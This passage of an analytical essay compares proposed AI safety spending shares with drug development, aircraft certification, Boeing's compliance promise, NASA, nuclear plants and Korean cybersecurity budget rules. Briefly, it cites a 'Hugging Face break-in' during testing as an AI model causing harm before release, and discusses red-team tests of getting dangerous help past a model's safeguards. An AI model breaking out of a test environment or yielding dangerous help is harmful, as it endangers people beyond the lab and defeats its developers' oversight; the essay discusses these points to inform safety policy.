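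Public money seems better spent on research that companies neglect. Companies already have reasons to pay for research that makes their models more reliable, but much less reason to pay for research that might show a product should be withdrawn, or that would help outsiders catch them breaking a promise. Public money for this neglected work is also less likely to replace company spending, since companies fund little of it.

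Scientists from China and the West proposed something similar at a meeting in Venice in 2024. Their statement, which Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, calls for independent global funds that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. States, philanthropists and companies would contribute to the funds, which would pay for basic safety research and for ways to check developers' claims without exposing their secrets. Independence would address the genome programme's main weakness, provided that the companies contributing money had no say over the grants. The statement doesn't specify whose research spending the third refers to. If it includes companies' spending, governments couldn't come close to paying for it alone.

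### How fast a small field can grow

Raising public safety spending from $84 million to $1 billion would require finding good uses for another $916 million a year. If the average research group received $500,000, that would fund more than 1,800 additional groups. Some of the money could go to computing instead of salaries, but researchers would still have to design the experiments.

After inflation, reported spending on nanotechnology safety doubled in four years, growing about 20 percent a year. At that rate, a twelvefold increase would take between 13 and 14 years. That is far too slow if the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably be able to fully automate coding by 2030. Nanotechnology researchers could perhaps have used more money sooner, though. In a GAO survey, outsiders who worked with the agencies named a lack of funding as one obstacle to collaboration.

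The genome programme attracted researchers quickly, at a much smaller scale. The NIH first invited applications in March 1989, and by September 1991 it had funded 25 research grants and ten conferences. A shortage of administrators can also limit growth. In 2000, advisers told the Department of Energy to expand the staff of its ethics programme, which had spent $18.2 million and had a staff of one. Training can increase the supply of researchers, but only slowly. The NIH programme spent 18 percent of its 2020 budget on training.

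A legal minimum that rises faster than the supply of good proposals will push officials to fund bad ones or relabel other research as safety. The genome law's exemption reduces that pressure, but the institute can then use the money for ordinary genome research. An AI law could instead reserve the unspent money for safety and release it as good proposals arrive. A lab's unused chip-hours are lost, but public money can be spent later if lawmakers allow it to carry over. A government might start at 5 percent and double the share each year until it reached a third in the fourth year, spending heavily on training and shared computing early on. If reviewers were still rejecting most proposals as too weak in the second year, the government should delay the next increase.

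## Comparing with drug development

People who want AI companies to spend more on safety often point to the drug industry. mxschons (2024), a physician who has worked in clinical trials, estimates in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* that 50 to 90 percent of drug development costs go to quality and safety, compared with a few percent at AI companies. If that's right, the one third that scientists want from AI companies looks modest. But the estimate counts almost every test of a drug as safety work, and most of the money goes to trials that also test whether the drug works.

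### What each stage of testing finds out

Before anyone takes a new drug, researchers study it in cells and animals. Some of these studies test whether the drug might treat the disease. The rest are toxicology studies, which test what damage the drug does and at what dose the damage starts.

Human trials then come in three phases, and *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* lists their usual sizes. Phase I tests the drug for side effects in 100 people or fewer. They are usually healthy volunteers, so this phase reveals little about benefit. Phase II tests the drug on 100 to 500 patients. It provides the first good evidence of whether the drug works and also shows its more common side effects. Phase III usually involves thousands of patients and compares benefit with harm across different groups and doses.

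The company then sends its results to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, which decides whether the drug's benefits justify its risks. Research after the drug goes on sale, called Phase IV, can reveal harms that are too rare or too slow to appear in earlier trials.

This last stage matters because trials can miss rare deaths. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) reports that a typical new drug goes through about three Phase III trials with about 630 patients each. If the drug kills one user in 10,000, the chance of even one such death among those 1,900 patients is only about one in six. If a million people later take the drug, it will kill about 100 of them.

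Drugs fail most often in Phase II. Only 36 percent go on to Phase III, presumably because many turn out not to work. A company would want to know whether its drug works even if it had no interest in safety.

### What companies spend at each stage

PhRMA, the trade association for large drug companies in the United States, surveys its members' research spending every year. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures* (2026), published by its European counterpart, EFPIA, gives the latest breakdown, for 2024.

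Sertkaya and colleagues, who worked for a consultancy and the US health department, estimated the cost of a new drug without relying on companies' own totals. They took costs per patient from databases covering thousands of trial contracts between 2000 and 2018, then multiplied them by the usual number of patients and trials. They put the cost at $173 million for the successful drug alone, $516 million with failed drugs included, and $879 million when they also counted the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

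| Stage | PhRMA members, 2024 | Successful drug alone | With failed drugs | With failed drugs and investors' return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 15.0% | 6.8% | 27.0% | 40.2% |
| Phases I to III | 44.6% | 68.0% | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Regulator's review | 2.7% | 1.5% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| After sale (Phase IV) | 7.7% | 23.7% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Uncategorised | 30.0% | none | none | none |
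| **Narrow safety share** | **22.7%** | **30.5%** | **34.9%** | **44.2%** |
| **Broad safety share** | **67.3%** | **98.5%** | **95.4%** | **97.2%** |

The narrow share counts work before human trials and after sale. The broad share adds all three phases of trials.

Counting failed drugs changes the shares a lot because they fail before Phase IV. Only 8.5 percent of drugs that enter animal testing reach the market, so a company tests about 12 in animals for each success. At $11.8 million each, that comes to $139 million per success. Phase IV costs about $41 million either way, so its share drops from 24 percent to 8 percent when failures are counted.

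Both sources' figures are less precise than they look. Sertkaya and colleagues had no good data on costs before human trials, so they assumed these were 44.6 percent of the cost of the trials, a ratio from an older study. PhRMA's members left 18.2 percent of their spending uncategorised in 2021, according to PhRMA (2022), and 30 percent in 2024. Phase IV's share fell from 12.9 to 7.7 percent over the same period, but companies may just have stopped labelling some of that spending.

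### How much of this is safety

The broad share is close to 100 percent in the independent study because it excludes only the regulator's review stage. PhRMA's figure would be 96 percent too without the uncategorised spending. A share this broad shows that drug companies test their drugs, but it shows hardly anything about how much they spend looking for harm.

The estimate by mxschons has the same problem. It divides a $1 billion drug into $330 million for failed candidates, $225 million for work before human trials, $335 million for trials and roughly $100 million for manufacturing. The first three items make up 89 percent of the total, but they include the cost of drugs that companies abandoned because they didn't work, which is hard to count as safety spending. mxschons concedes that the costs are hard to separate.

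Even the narrow share, 22.7 percent, is probably too high. PhRMA's category for work before human trials covers everything from first making the substance to first giving it to a person, so it includes a lot besides toxicology. Its Phase IV category covers any research after a drug goes on sale, which could include trials of new uses. If a third of the early work and half of the late work were about harm, and both fractions are guesses, the share would fall to 8.9 percent. There is a good case for counting Phase I as well, since safety is its main purpose, and adding it would raise the share to 15.9 percent.

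So the same budget can yield a safety share of 9 percent or 67 percent, depending on what counts as safety spending. The low figure isn't far from Anthropic's 6 percent, though the drug figure is a share of money and Anthropic's is a share of compute. A comparison using the high figure should also count an AI lab's tests of how well its models work, because drug trials test both whether a drug is safe and whether it works.

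Another reason testing takes a large share of a drug's budget is that the drug itself is cheap to create. If a company spends $10 million creating a drug and $100 million testing it, testing is 91 percent of the total. If an AI lab also spends $100 million on testing, but $1 billion on training the model, testing is only 9 percent.

### Why the law sets no ratio

A drug company can't sell a drug until it convinces the regulator that the drug is safe and effective enough for the patients who will take it. The company spends whatever it costs to produce that evidence, and no rule sets the fraction of its research budget that must go to safety.

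The percentages therefore vary widely under the same law. For drugs that treat pain, Phases I to III account for 86 percent of the money spent on a successful drug. For stomach and bowel drugs they account for 41 percent, mostly because Phase IV is expensive. The lower share is not evidence that the makers of stomach drugs run careless trials.

The drug industry has one fixed ratio, but it covers research of every kind. PhRMA admits only companies that spend at least 10 percent of their sales on research and development, averaged over three years, and at least $200 million a year. Pink Sheet's *Putting The 'Big' Back In PhRMA* reports that the association dropped 22 companies, about 42 percent of its members, when it tightened its criteria. Losing membership is a real penalty for missing a ratio, but the association's aim was to limit membership to research-based companies, not to make drugs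 safer.

### The studies companies owe after approval

The FDA often approves a drug while questions remain, such as whether it causes a rare heart problem or how it affects children. The FDA can require the company to answer them after the drug goes on sale, or the company can agree in writing to do a study that the law doesn't require. Either way, the study normally has a schedule, and the company has to report on it every year until the FDA closes it.

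The FDA publishes the overall results. A 1997 law told it to do so annually, and FDA (2003) announced the first report six years later. The latest, FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, covers studies as they stood on September 30, 2024. This table follows the ones that the FDA and companies set up in fiscal year 2018:

| Status in September 2024 | Required studies (316) | Agreed studies (100) |
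|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 35% | 69% |
| Final report submitted, FDA yet to decide | 6% | 6% |
| Under way and on schedule | 10% | 2% |
| Not yet due to start | 4% | 0% |
| Behind schedule | 24% | 10% |
| Company released from the study | 20% | 13% |

After six years or so, drug companies had fulfilled about a third of the studies they were legally required to do, and nearly a quarter were late. They did much better on the studies they had agreed to voluntarily. But the required studies include many that are hard to run, such as trials in children, so the difference doesn't show that voluntary promises work better than legal ones.

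The report's headline figure is more favorable. Of the 1,636 required studies still open, 70 percent were on schedule. But that includes 616 studies that weren't due to start yet. Of the other 1,020, 48 percent had fallen behind or stopped early. This overstates how often studies go off schedule, because finished studies leave the list and late ones stay on it. Of the open studies of serious safety risks, 25 percent were off schedule.

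A late study isn't always the company's fault. Patients may not want to join a trial of a drug they can already get from their doctor. Even when the FDA accepts that a company needs more time, it generally keeps judging the study by its original dates. This prevents a company from making a late study count as on time by moving the deadline.

Most of the studies are eventually closed, but not always because the company completed them. FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* tracks those that were open in September 2007. By the end of 2024, only 28 of the 1,553 at the FDA's main drug centre were still open. Companies had fulfilled 72 percent, and the FDA had released them from another 26 percent, for instance because a study was no longer feasible or useful.

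The list took work to maintain. In the first review of those older studies, an outside contractor couldn't determine the status of 39, and another 30 weren't in the database. Companies still fail to file some of their annual status reports, including 13 percent of those due in fiscal year 2024.

Outsiders can see how many promises drug companies have kept, how many are late and how many the regulator has dropped. No AI company has published nearly as good a record of its safety spending. An AI company could easily publish a similar record, listing each promised safety study with the model it covers, its original dates and its current status.

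Companies finish the trials they need for approval because they can't sell the drug without them. Once the drug is on sale, they have much less reason to finish studies on time, although the FDA can take enforcement action against a company that misses a required deadline without good cause. An AI regulator should therefore ask for the most important evidence before release and leave as little as possible for later.

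### What carries over to AI

Demanding evidence before release would make sense for AI, but drug trials test a finished product, and AI labs keep changing their models. The molecule in a Phase III trial is the one patients will later take, and a company that modifies it needs new studies. Phase I alone lasts about 28 months on average, and in that time an AI lab may replace its model several times and adjust it many times in between.

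Labs could run a full set of tests for large changes and a short one for small changes. But it is hard to tell which changes are small, as OpenAI found with its model for long tasks.

Regulators also approve a drug for particular patients and conditions. mxschons suggests that AI companies should similarly narrow the intended uses of their models, so that they can test those uses properly. This could work for a model that reads X-rays, but it would be much harder for a general assistant, which customers buy because it does so many things.

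Drug trials measure what happens to patients who take the drug, not what happens if somebody uses it as a poison. mxschons still proposes using the same statistics to test AI models for misuse. If 3,000 independent teams try to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one such team in 1,000 would succeed. The test would cost $3 million at $1,000 per team, or $3 billion at $1 million per team. The higher figure is about 100 times the cost of the Phase III trial mxschons uses for comparison.

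That would be much better evidence than a handful of experts failing to break a model, which is closer to what labs do now. But side effects don't spread from one patient to the next, whereas a team that finds a way past a model's safeguards can post it online for everyone else. A drug's side effect might be tolerable if it occurred one time in 1,000, while a method of making a weapon that worked that often might be disastrous.

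The biggest difference is that an AI model can cause harm outside the lab before its developer releases it. An unapproved drug can hurt the volunteers in its trials, but it can't leave the laboratory by itself. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a rule that applied only when a company wanted to sell a model would have come too late to prevent it. An AI regulator would therefore need to demand some evidence before a lab runs a powerful model internally.

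## Comparing with aircraft and nuclear engineering

Aircraft makers, like drug companies, must satisfy a regulator before they can sell a product. But much of their safety work happens during design, so its cost is hard to separate from the cost of the aircraft. No rule fixes the share of their budget that must go to safety, as the Chinese and Korean rules do for builders. Regulators instead demand more evidence for the parts whose failure would do more harm.

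### Designing for rare failures

Aircraft engineers begin with a hazard analysis. They list what each system does, then ask what would happen if it stopped working or acted at the wrong moment. They rate the worst result on a five-step scale: no effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the rating, the rarer the failure has to be. A catastrophic failure may happen at most about once in a billion flight-hours, and a major one, which might overload the crew, about once in 100,000.

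If a false sensor reading could crash an aircraft, a sensor that gives one every 100,000 hours is 10,000 times too unreliable to meet a limit of once in a billion hours. Engineers can install two sensors and have the aircraft act only when both agree. If the sensors fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which meets the limit. Something like ice could block both at once, so engineers also look for shared causes of failure. The second sensor is there for safety, but its price, wiring and weight are an ordinary part of building the aircraft.

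This arithmetic doesn't work for software, which fails because of mistakes in its design rather than wear. The industry's standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, therefore sets how carefully a company must develop and check each program. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes the standard's five levels, which run from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Each level has a list of objectives the company must show it has met, and someone other than the person who did the work has to check some of them.

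| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect | 0 | 0 |

Mobility Engineering explains that the software must be traceable in both directions. An inspector should be able to follow a requirement to the code that implements it, and follow the code back to a requirement, which exposes code that no requirement calls for. Besides testing, the checks listed in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* include reviews of plans and designs, and analysis where tests would be inconclusive or too expensive.

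### Two pieces of software on one aircraft

A flight-control program might push the aircraft's nose down when three conditions hold: the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. Level C requires only one test of this command, with all three conditions true so that the command runs. Level B also requires a test in which it doesn't run. At Level A, the company must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes four tests: one with all three true, and three with a different condition false each time. For a command with ten such conditions, Level A would take 11 tests and Level B would still take two.

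Suppose the same company also writes a Level D program that records cabin temperatures for mechanics. Each program costs $1 million to design and write. The costs of checking are hypothetical.

| | Writing | Checking | Checking as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control (Level A) | $1 million | $2 million | 67% |
| Temperature log (Level D) | $1 million | $0.25 million | 20% |
| Both | $2 million | $2.25 million | 53% |

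If the company adds a $5 million Level E system for showing films, the share falls from 53 to 24 percent, though the aircraft is no more dangerous. If it had promised to keep the share at 53 percent, it would have to spend another $5.6 million on checks that the film system doesn't need.

A single safety share for a whole AI company has the same weakness, because an agent that can change the company's own training code needs far more checking than a chatbot that suggests recipes. A company could promise a separate minimum for each level of danger, but someone would have to assign the levels honestly, and the company would save money by choosing low ones.

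### What certification adds to the cost

The percentages people quote for the added cost of certifying software are mostly lore. IBM's *DO-178C compliance* puts the increase in a project's cost at "anywhere from 25 percent to 40 percent". AFuzion, a consultancy, gives 20 to 40 percent for the previous version of the standard. Both companies sell help with compliance. Their figures may be about right, but nobody can observe what the same project would have cost without the standard, and a range this wide for every kind of project is a rough estimate at best.

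These increases are also easy to misread as shares of the total. A 25 percent increase makes the extra work 20 percent of the new total (25 ÷ 125), and a 40 percent increase makes it about 29 percent (40 ÷ 140).

The extra work for certification is also only part of the checking. AFuzion's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* compares certified software with good financial or consumer software, which companies already test. Suppose ordinary software costs $100,000, including $30,000 for testing, and certification adds $40,000 of further checks. Certification then accounts for 29 percent of the total, but all the checking together accounts for half ($70,000 ÷ $140,000).

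AFuzion also calls it a myth that the biggest jump in cost comes between Levels B and A. The number of objectives is consistent with this, since moving from B to A adds only two while moving from D to C adds 36. But objectives differ greatly in how much work they take, so their number is a rough guide to cost at best.

There seems to be no reliable public figure for safety's share of the cost of developing a whole airliner. The time certification takes is easier to find. Boeing received permission in the last quarter of 2025 to begin the final phase of certification flight tests for its 737-10, and the aircraft won approval in October 2026, roughly a year after that phase began (Boeing, 2026). An AI lab that had to wait a year for one phase of testing would probably mind the delay more than the cost of the tests.

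Even after the design is approved, Boeing has to certify to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that each 737 MAX it delivers to an American customer matches that design and is safe to fly. It must do this before delivery. The employee who signs the certificate relies on the factory's records, so if those records are wrong or incomplete, the certificate may be wrong too.

### How the 737 MAX got through

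Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. MCAS followed a rule much like the one in the example above, and it did what its designers had specified. The problem was that they had let a single sensor trigger the command, and passing all four tests at Level A wouldn't have revealed this.

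Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Boeing had also made the system about four times as powerful during development. The amount of checking depends on the hazard rating, so a rating that is too low weakens all the checks that follow. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it rated a model's danger once and then gave the model new tools.

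Boeing has admitted that its employees deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need, so the group based its decision on incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS. Rules that require a safety result instead of a safety budget depend on the company telling the truth about its product.

### Boeing's promise of $455 million

In January 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the case if the company built an effective anti-fraud programme and met other conditions. In May 2024, the department said Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing had known that workers were doing assembly steps out of order, which makes defects more likely, but senior executives had prioritised moving aircraft through the factory.

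Under the Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and invest at least $455 million in its compliance, quality and safety programmes over three years of probation. A judge rejected the deal in December 2024. According to Richer of the Associated Press, the judge objected that diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the monitor who would oversee Boeing. The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) kept the sum but dropped the guilty plea and the monitor.

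| | Plea agreement, July 2024 | Non-prosecution agreement, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum investment | $455 million | $455 million |
| Period | Three years of probation | From July 24, 2024 to at least May 29, 2027 |
| Outside overseer | Monitor selected by the government | Consultant selected by Boeing |
| Reporting | Annual report, with a public summary | Reports to the Justice Department, with proof of spending at least twice a year |

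The final agreement lasts two years from the day Boeing signed it or hired the consultant, whichever came later. Money spent on carrying out the consultant's recommendations counts toward the total, but the consultant's fees don't, so Boeing can't meet part of the promise by paying for its own supervision.

The baseline is much less satisfactory, because it covers only compliance, while spending on quality and safety also counts toward the promise. The plea agreement described the sum as about 75 percent more per year than Boeing planned to spend on compliance in 2024. Over three years, $455 million is about $152 million a year, so the compliance budget must have been around $87 million.

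The final agreement's period is slightly shorter, which raises the required average to about $160 million a year. If Boeing kept its compliance budget at $87 million, the other $73 million a year would have to come from quality and safety. Boeing delivered 600 airliners in 2025, so it almost certainly spent more than that on quality already. The agreement doesn't limit the total to new spending, so Boeing might be able to meet it without spending any more. The Justice Department could refuse to accept this, but it would have been simpler to state what Boeing was already spending on all three programmes.

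Compared with Boeing's size, the sum is small:

| | Boeing's total | $160 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | $66.5 billion | 0.24% |
| Revenue, 2025 | $89.5 billion | 0.18% |
| Research and development, 2024 | $3.8 billion | 4.2% |
| Research and development, 2025 | $3.6 billion | 4.4% |

A promise of 20 percent of Boeing's research and development spending would have been about $720 million in 2025, four and a half times as much. The comparison is only a guide to scale, since much of the promised money goes to factories and offices rather than research. It also doesn't show the total share Boeing spends on safety, because the hazard analysis, spare sensors and flight tests behind each aircraft are mostly outside these programmes and presumably cost far more.

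The case against Boeing is now closed. In November 2025 Judge Reed O'Connor granted the government's request to dismiss the charge, though he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Fortune, 2025). He agreed with victims' relatives that Boeing needed independent monitoring, according to FlightGlobal. An appeals court rejected the relatives' challenges, and its decision took effect in June 2026.

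Outsiders cannot tell whether Boeing has kept the promise. The deadline is at least several months away, and the Department of Justice's public page on the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, lists agreements and court rulings but no accounts of the spending. Boeing also paid a $3.1 million fine in 2026, described in Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026), but the fine doesn't show whether Boeing kept the promise. It relates to violations around January 2024, when a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and the spending period began six months later.

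This is still a better promise than OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of compute. Boeing promised a definite sum, the period has a clear start, and the government sees proof twice a year. If Boeing falls short, the government can extend the agreement by up to a year or prosecute the company, but the decision is entirely the government's. After Boeing broke the 2021 agreement, it had to pay a further $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to victims' families, but it avoided a conviction. Payments of that size would badly hurt a smaller company but may not deter one with Boeing's revenue.

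### Who controls the safety budget at NASA

NASA's experience shows the risk of promising an amount for safety without settling who controls the money. The space shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing. The accident board found that the shuttle programme's safety staff largely depended on the programme for their funding, which made it harder for them to act as independent advisers.

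The board wanted NASA to create an independent engineering authority with power over technical requirements, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs. It also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, but it didn't recommend a percentage to spend on safety.

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly depended on research executives for extra chips, was in a similar position. A safety team that controls 5 percent of a lab's compute might do more than one that is promised 20 percent but has to request it each quarter. An independent team may know less about what the engineers are doing, but a lab can give the team its own budget and still have it work beside them.

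NASA's budget also shows why the name of a budget line can't establish how much is spent on safety. In 2024, the line called "Safety, Security and Mission Services" was about $3.1 billion of a $24.9 billion total, or 12.6 percent. Much of that money pays for running NASA's centres, including their buildings and computer systems. The share spent on what engineers would call safety is much smaller, and calculating it would also require going through the programmes' own budgets.

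### The nuclear figure

People sometimes say that safety makes up 20 to 30 percent or more of the cost of building a nuclear plant. One of the AI proposals took its 25 percent figure from this claim. The claim seems to have no clear study, date or definition behind it, so it's best treated as unverified, even if it turns out to be roughly right.

The missing definition of safety spending could by itself change the answer greatly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant costs $10 billion. The containment building, which should hold radioactive material in after an accident, costs $1 billion, and emergency cooling and backup power cost another $1 billion. Safety is then 20 percent of the total. Counting $1.5 billion of extra inspections and paperwork raises the share to 35 percent. Counting the $1 billion reactor vessel, which both produces the plant's heat and keeps radioactive material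 inside, raises it to 45 percent. Anyone calculating a real share would face the same choices.

It's also easy to confuse safety's share of a cost with its share of a cost increase. If a plant's price rises from $4 billion to $8 billion and new safety rules cause 30 percent of the rise, those rules account for $1.2 billion, or 15 percent of the new price.

Capital costs change for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Paper reactors and paper tigers* (2025) notes that the Vogtle plant in the United States opened seven years late and far over budget, and that Britain's Hinkley C is also years behind schedule. If delays doubled every cost in the example except the $2 billion of safety equipment, safety's share would fall from 20 to 11 percent even though the equipment stayed the same.

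The share can rise for equally bad reasons. A study quoted by the online commenter epistasis found that the cost of containment buildings in the United States had more than doubled, mainly because construction workers got less done. In recent plants, their productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected. If slow work doubled the cost of containment in the example, safety's share would rise from 20 to 27 percent without adding any protection.

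Even a reliable figure would be a poor guide to how much an AI lab should spend on safety research. A nuclear company pays for containment every time it builds a plant, using a design engineers already understand. The closest AI equivalents are running costs like monitoring. Safety research is different because a lab can use the results on every later model.

The industries also differ in the spending from which a fixed share would be taken. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, nuclear power has high capital costs and very low fuel costs, so most of the money goes into construction. An AI lab keeps paying for compute to serve its customers after it has trained a model. A quarter of construction costs would therefore be a very different sum from a quarter of compute.

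A better design can also lower the share spent on safety. A reactor cooled by natural circulation might need fewer emergency pumps and could well be safer. Similarly, a cheaper detector would lower the share an AI lab spends on monitoring.

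## Comparing with cybersecurity

Companies use a ratio to describe their cybersecurity effort more often than drug companies or aircraft makers use one to describe their safety work. The ratio is usually security spending divided by the IT budget. Heads of security quote the average when they ask for more money, and governments have turned similar ratios into rules and targets.

### How much of the IT budget goes to security

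Recent surveys put the share at roughly a tenth. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives 9 percent. The *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) from the research firm IANS gives 10.9 percent for a mostly American sample. *국내 금융권 정보보호 예산 비중 10.2%…AI 투자는 '자체 구축' 집중* (류, 2026) gives 10.2 percent for South Korean finance.

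| | EU | Mostly US | South Korean finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security's share of the IT budget | 9% (2024) | 10.9% (2025) | 10.2% (2025) |
| A year earlier | 9% | 11.9% | 9.7% |
| Sample | 1,080 organisations in critical sectors | 587 heads of security | 139 companies |
| Kind of average | Median | Mean | Average security budget ÷ average IT budget |

These figures are less comparable than they look, partly because each uses a different kind of average. Suppose three companies have IT budgets of $10 million, $20 million and $200 million, and spend 20, 9 and 4 percent of them on security. The median share is 9 percent and the mean is 11 percent, but security gets only 5.1 percent of the combined budgets. The EU survey shows a similar gap because the biggest IT spenders tend to give security a smaller share. Its average organisation spent €6.9 million on security and €94.6 million on IT,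 a ratio of 7.3 percent.

The samples differ too. Everyone who answered the IANS survey runs security for a company, 88 percent of them are in the United States, and 42 percent work in finance or technology. ENISA's interviewers also called hospitals, water companies and public bodies, and asked for rough estimates. Companies without a head of security probably spend less on security, so the IANS sample is likely to give a higher figure.

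The definition of security spending can matter even more. *NIS Investments 2025 Survey data companion document* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) includes equipment, software, staff, contractors and outsourcing in both budgets. In the IANS survey, staff take 39 percent of the security budget. Leaving staff out of the numerator alone would lower the share from 10.9 to 6.6 percent.

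A falling share of IT spending doesn't always mean a company cares less about security. 비즈한국's *To Avoid Another Lotte Card Incident…* gives figures for two Korean cryptocurrency exchanges. At Bithumb, the share fell from 18.3 percent in 2020 to 9.9 percent in 2024, while security spending doubled and security staff tripled. At Dunamu, the share rose from 6.4 to 9.4 percent in one year, mainly because other IT spending fell. If Dunamu's IT budget had stayed the same, the share would have reached only 6.8 percent.

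The American share also fell in 2025, although security budgets grew by 4 percent on average. IANS attributes the fall to faster growth in IT spending. If the same companies had answered the survey in both years, IT spending would have had to grow by 13 or 14 percent to produce such a fall, so changes in which companies answered may explain part of it.

The ratio is a useful benchmark for spotting a company that spends far less than similar ones, but it doesn't show how much is enough. If every company copies the average, the average reflects only that copying. This would be a bigger problem in AI, which has only a few leading labs. If the others treated Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute as normal, it could become the standard without anyone having argued that it is enough.

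### Korea's 5-5-7 rule

South Korea turned the benchmark into a rule after hackers crippled the systems of Nonghyup, a large bank, in April 2011. Later that year, regulators told financial companies to aim for three minimums: 5 percent of staff in IT, 5 percent of IT staff in security, and 7 percent of the IT budget for security. A bank with 10,000 employees would need 500 people in IT and 25 of them in security to meet the staffing minimums.

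The minimums were based on what companies abroad were spending. *A study on Information Protection Manpower and Budget Adequacy* (Lim and Kim, 2016) reports that Korean banks spent 3.4 percent of their IT budgets on security at the end of 2010, when the world average was 4.6 percent. The supervisor first recommended 5 percent, and the regulation then set a minimum of 7 percent. Because the regulation only required companies to "endeavour" to reach the minimums, a shortfall was hard to punish.

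Lim and Kim also give averages for the whole financial sector:

| | Minimum | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT staff as a share of all staff | 5% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Security staff as a share of IT staff | 5% | 5.4% | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| Security as a share of the IT budget | 7% | not given | 9.2% | 10.3% |

The sector was well above both security minimums but seems to have missed the one for IT staff. However, under the rule, a company could count some contractors and subsidiaries' employees as IT staff while leaving contractors out of its total staff, so its official share could be higher than the one in the table. These averages also don't show how many companies complied, since a few big spenders could raise them even if many companies fell short.

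Korean banks' security share rose from 3.4 percent in 2010 to 9.7 percent in 2014. The rule and the fear of another attack probably both contributed, but there was no similar group of Korean banks outside the rule to compare them with.

The rule fitted some institutions badly. Korea's farming, fishing and credit cooperatives had about 150,000 employees in 2014 and left most of their IT and security to five national federations. A federation could calculate its minimum from its own staff alone, however many cooperatives it protected. Lim and Kim applied the rule's ratios to the cooperatives' staff and found that the federations needed about 280 security workers for them but had only 37. An AI company could create a similar gap by promising a share of one subsidiary's compute while that subsidiary did the safety work for the whole group.

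### The thefts the rule didn't prevent

The rule was in force when a contractor stole the details of about 100 million card accounts from three Korean companies, KB Kookmin Card, NH Nonghyup Card and Lotte Card. The thefts began in December 2012 and continued for about a year, according to *Measures to Prevent a Recurrence of Personal Data Breach* (2014) by the FSC, the financial regulator. The contractor worked for a credit-rating company, and the job included access to the card companies' systems.

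No public figures show whether the three companies met the minimums. Whether or not they did, a bigger budget might not have stopped someone they had given access. The regulator banned them from issuing new cards for three months and fined each 6 million won, about $5,600. The FSC's *Comprehensive Measures to Protect Personal Data in the Financial Sector* (2014) then set out a plan to raise such fines to 50 million won, which was still tiny for a card company.

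The 5-5-7 rule lapsed around the start of 2020. The average security share has stayed above 7 percent since then, so most of the money probably didn't depend on the rule by the time it lapsed. But the average was almost the same in 2025 as in 2014, although the threat had changed a great deal.

Lotte Card had another large breach in August 2025, when a hacker took the data of about three million customers. Its security share had dropped from 14.2 percent in 2020 to 9.0 percent, the largest fall among Korea's eight big card companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lotte Card's Information Security Budget Share Plunged to 9% Last Year*. The figure excludes labour costs, and the company's owner, MBK Partners, objected that Lotte Card had also been investing in staff. Both shares were above the old 7 percent minimum.

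The supervisor blamed poor protection of Lotte Card's online payment system. In July 2026, it suspended part of the company's business for six weeks and fined it 5 billion won, according to the official sanction notice. The fine was about half of what Lotte Card had budgeted for security in 2025.

### What Korea did after the 2026 attacks

In autumn 2026, attackers hit a series of companies that were spending more on security than the level set by the old rule. 도 (2026), in *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검*, reports 40 incidents at 37 financial companies in about five weeks, with some 473,000 leaked records. As 류 (2026) describes in *탈탈 털린 은행권, 계정·접근관리 대수술*, the attackers who targeted banks used weakly controlled accounts in systems for loan agents, employees and contractors. They mostly avoided the core systems that handle deposits and loans.

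The regulators responded with inspections and penalties, and none of the measures they announced that November brings back a required budget share. *대형 금융사 보안 취약점 점검 연 2회로…IT자산 관리 의무화* (이, 2026) describes a draft regulation that would require every financial company to list its IT systems and name someone responsible for them. Large companies would have to have their weaknesses checked twice a year instead of once. The supervisor also supports fines of up to 3 percent of revenue for companies that ignore basic controls, and may adjust the fees it charges to encourage security spending, according to *이찬진, 금융사 '해킹' CEO 책임 강조⋯'매출 3%' 과징금 추진* (성, 2026).

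This change seems sensible, because a list of systems could have exposed the neglected accounts, while a company could meet a 7 percent minimum without looking at them.

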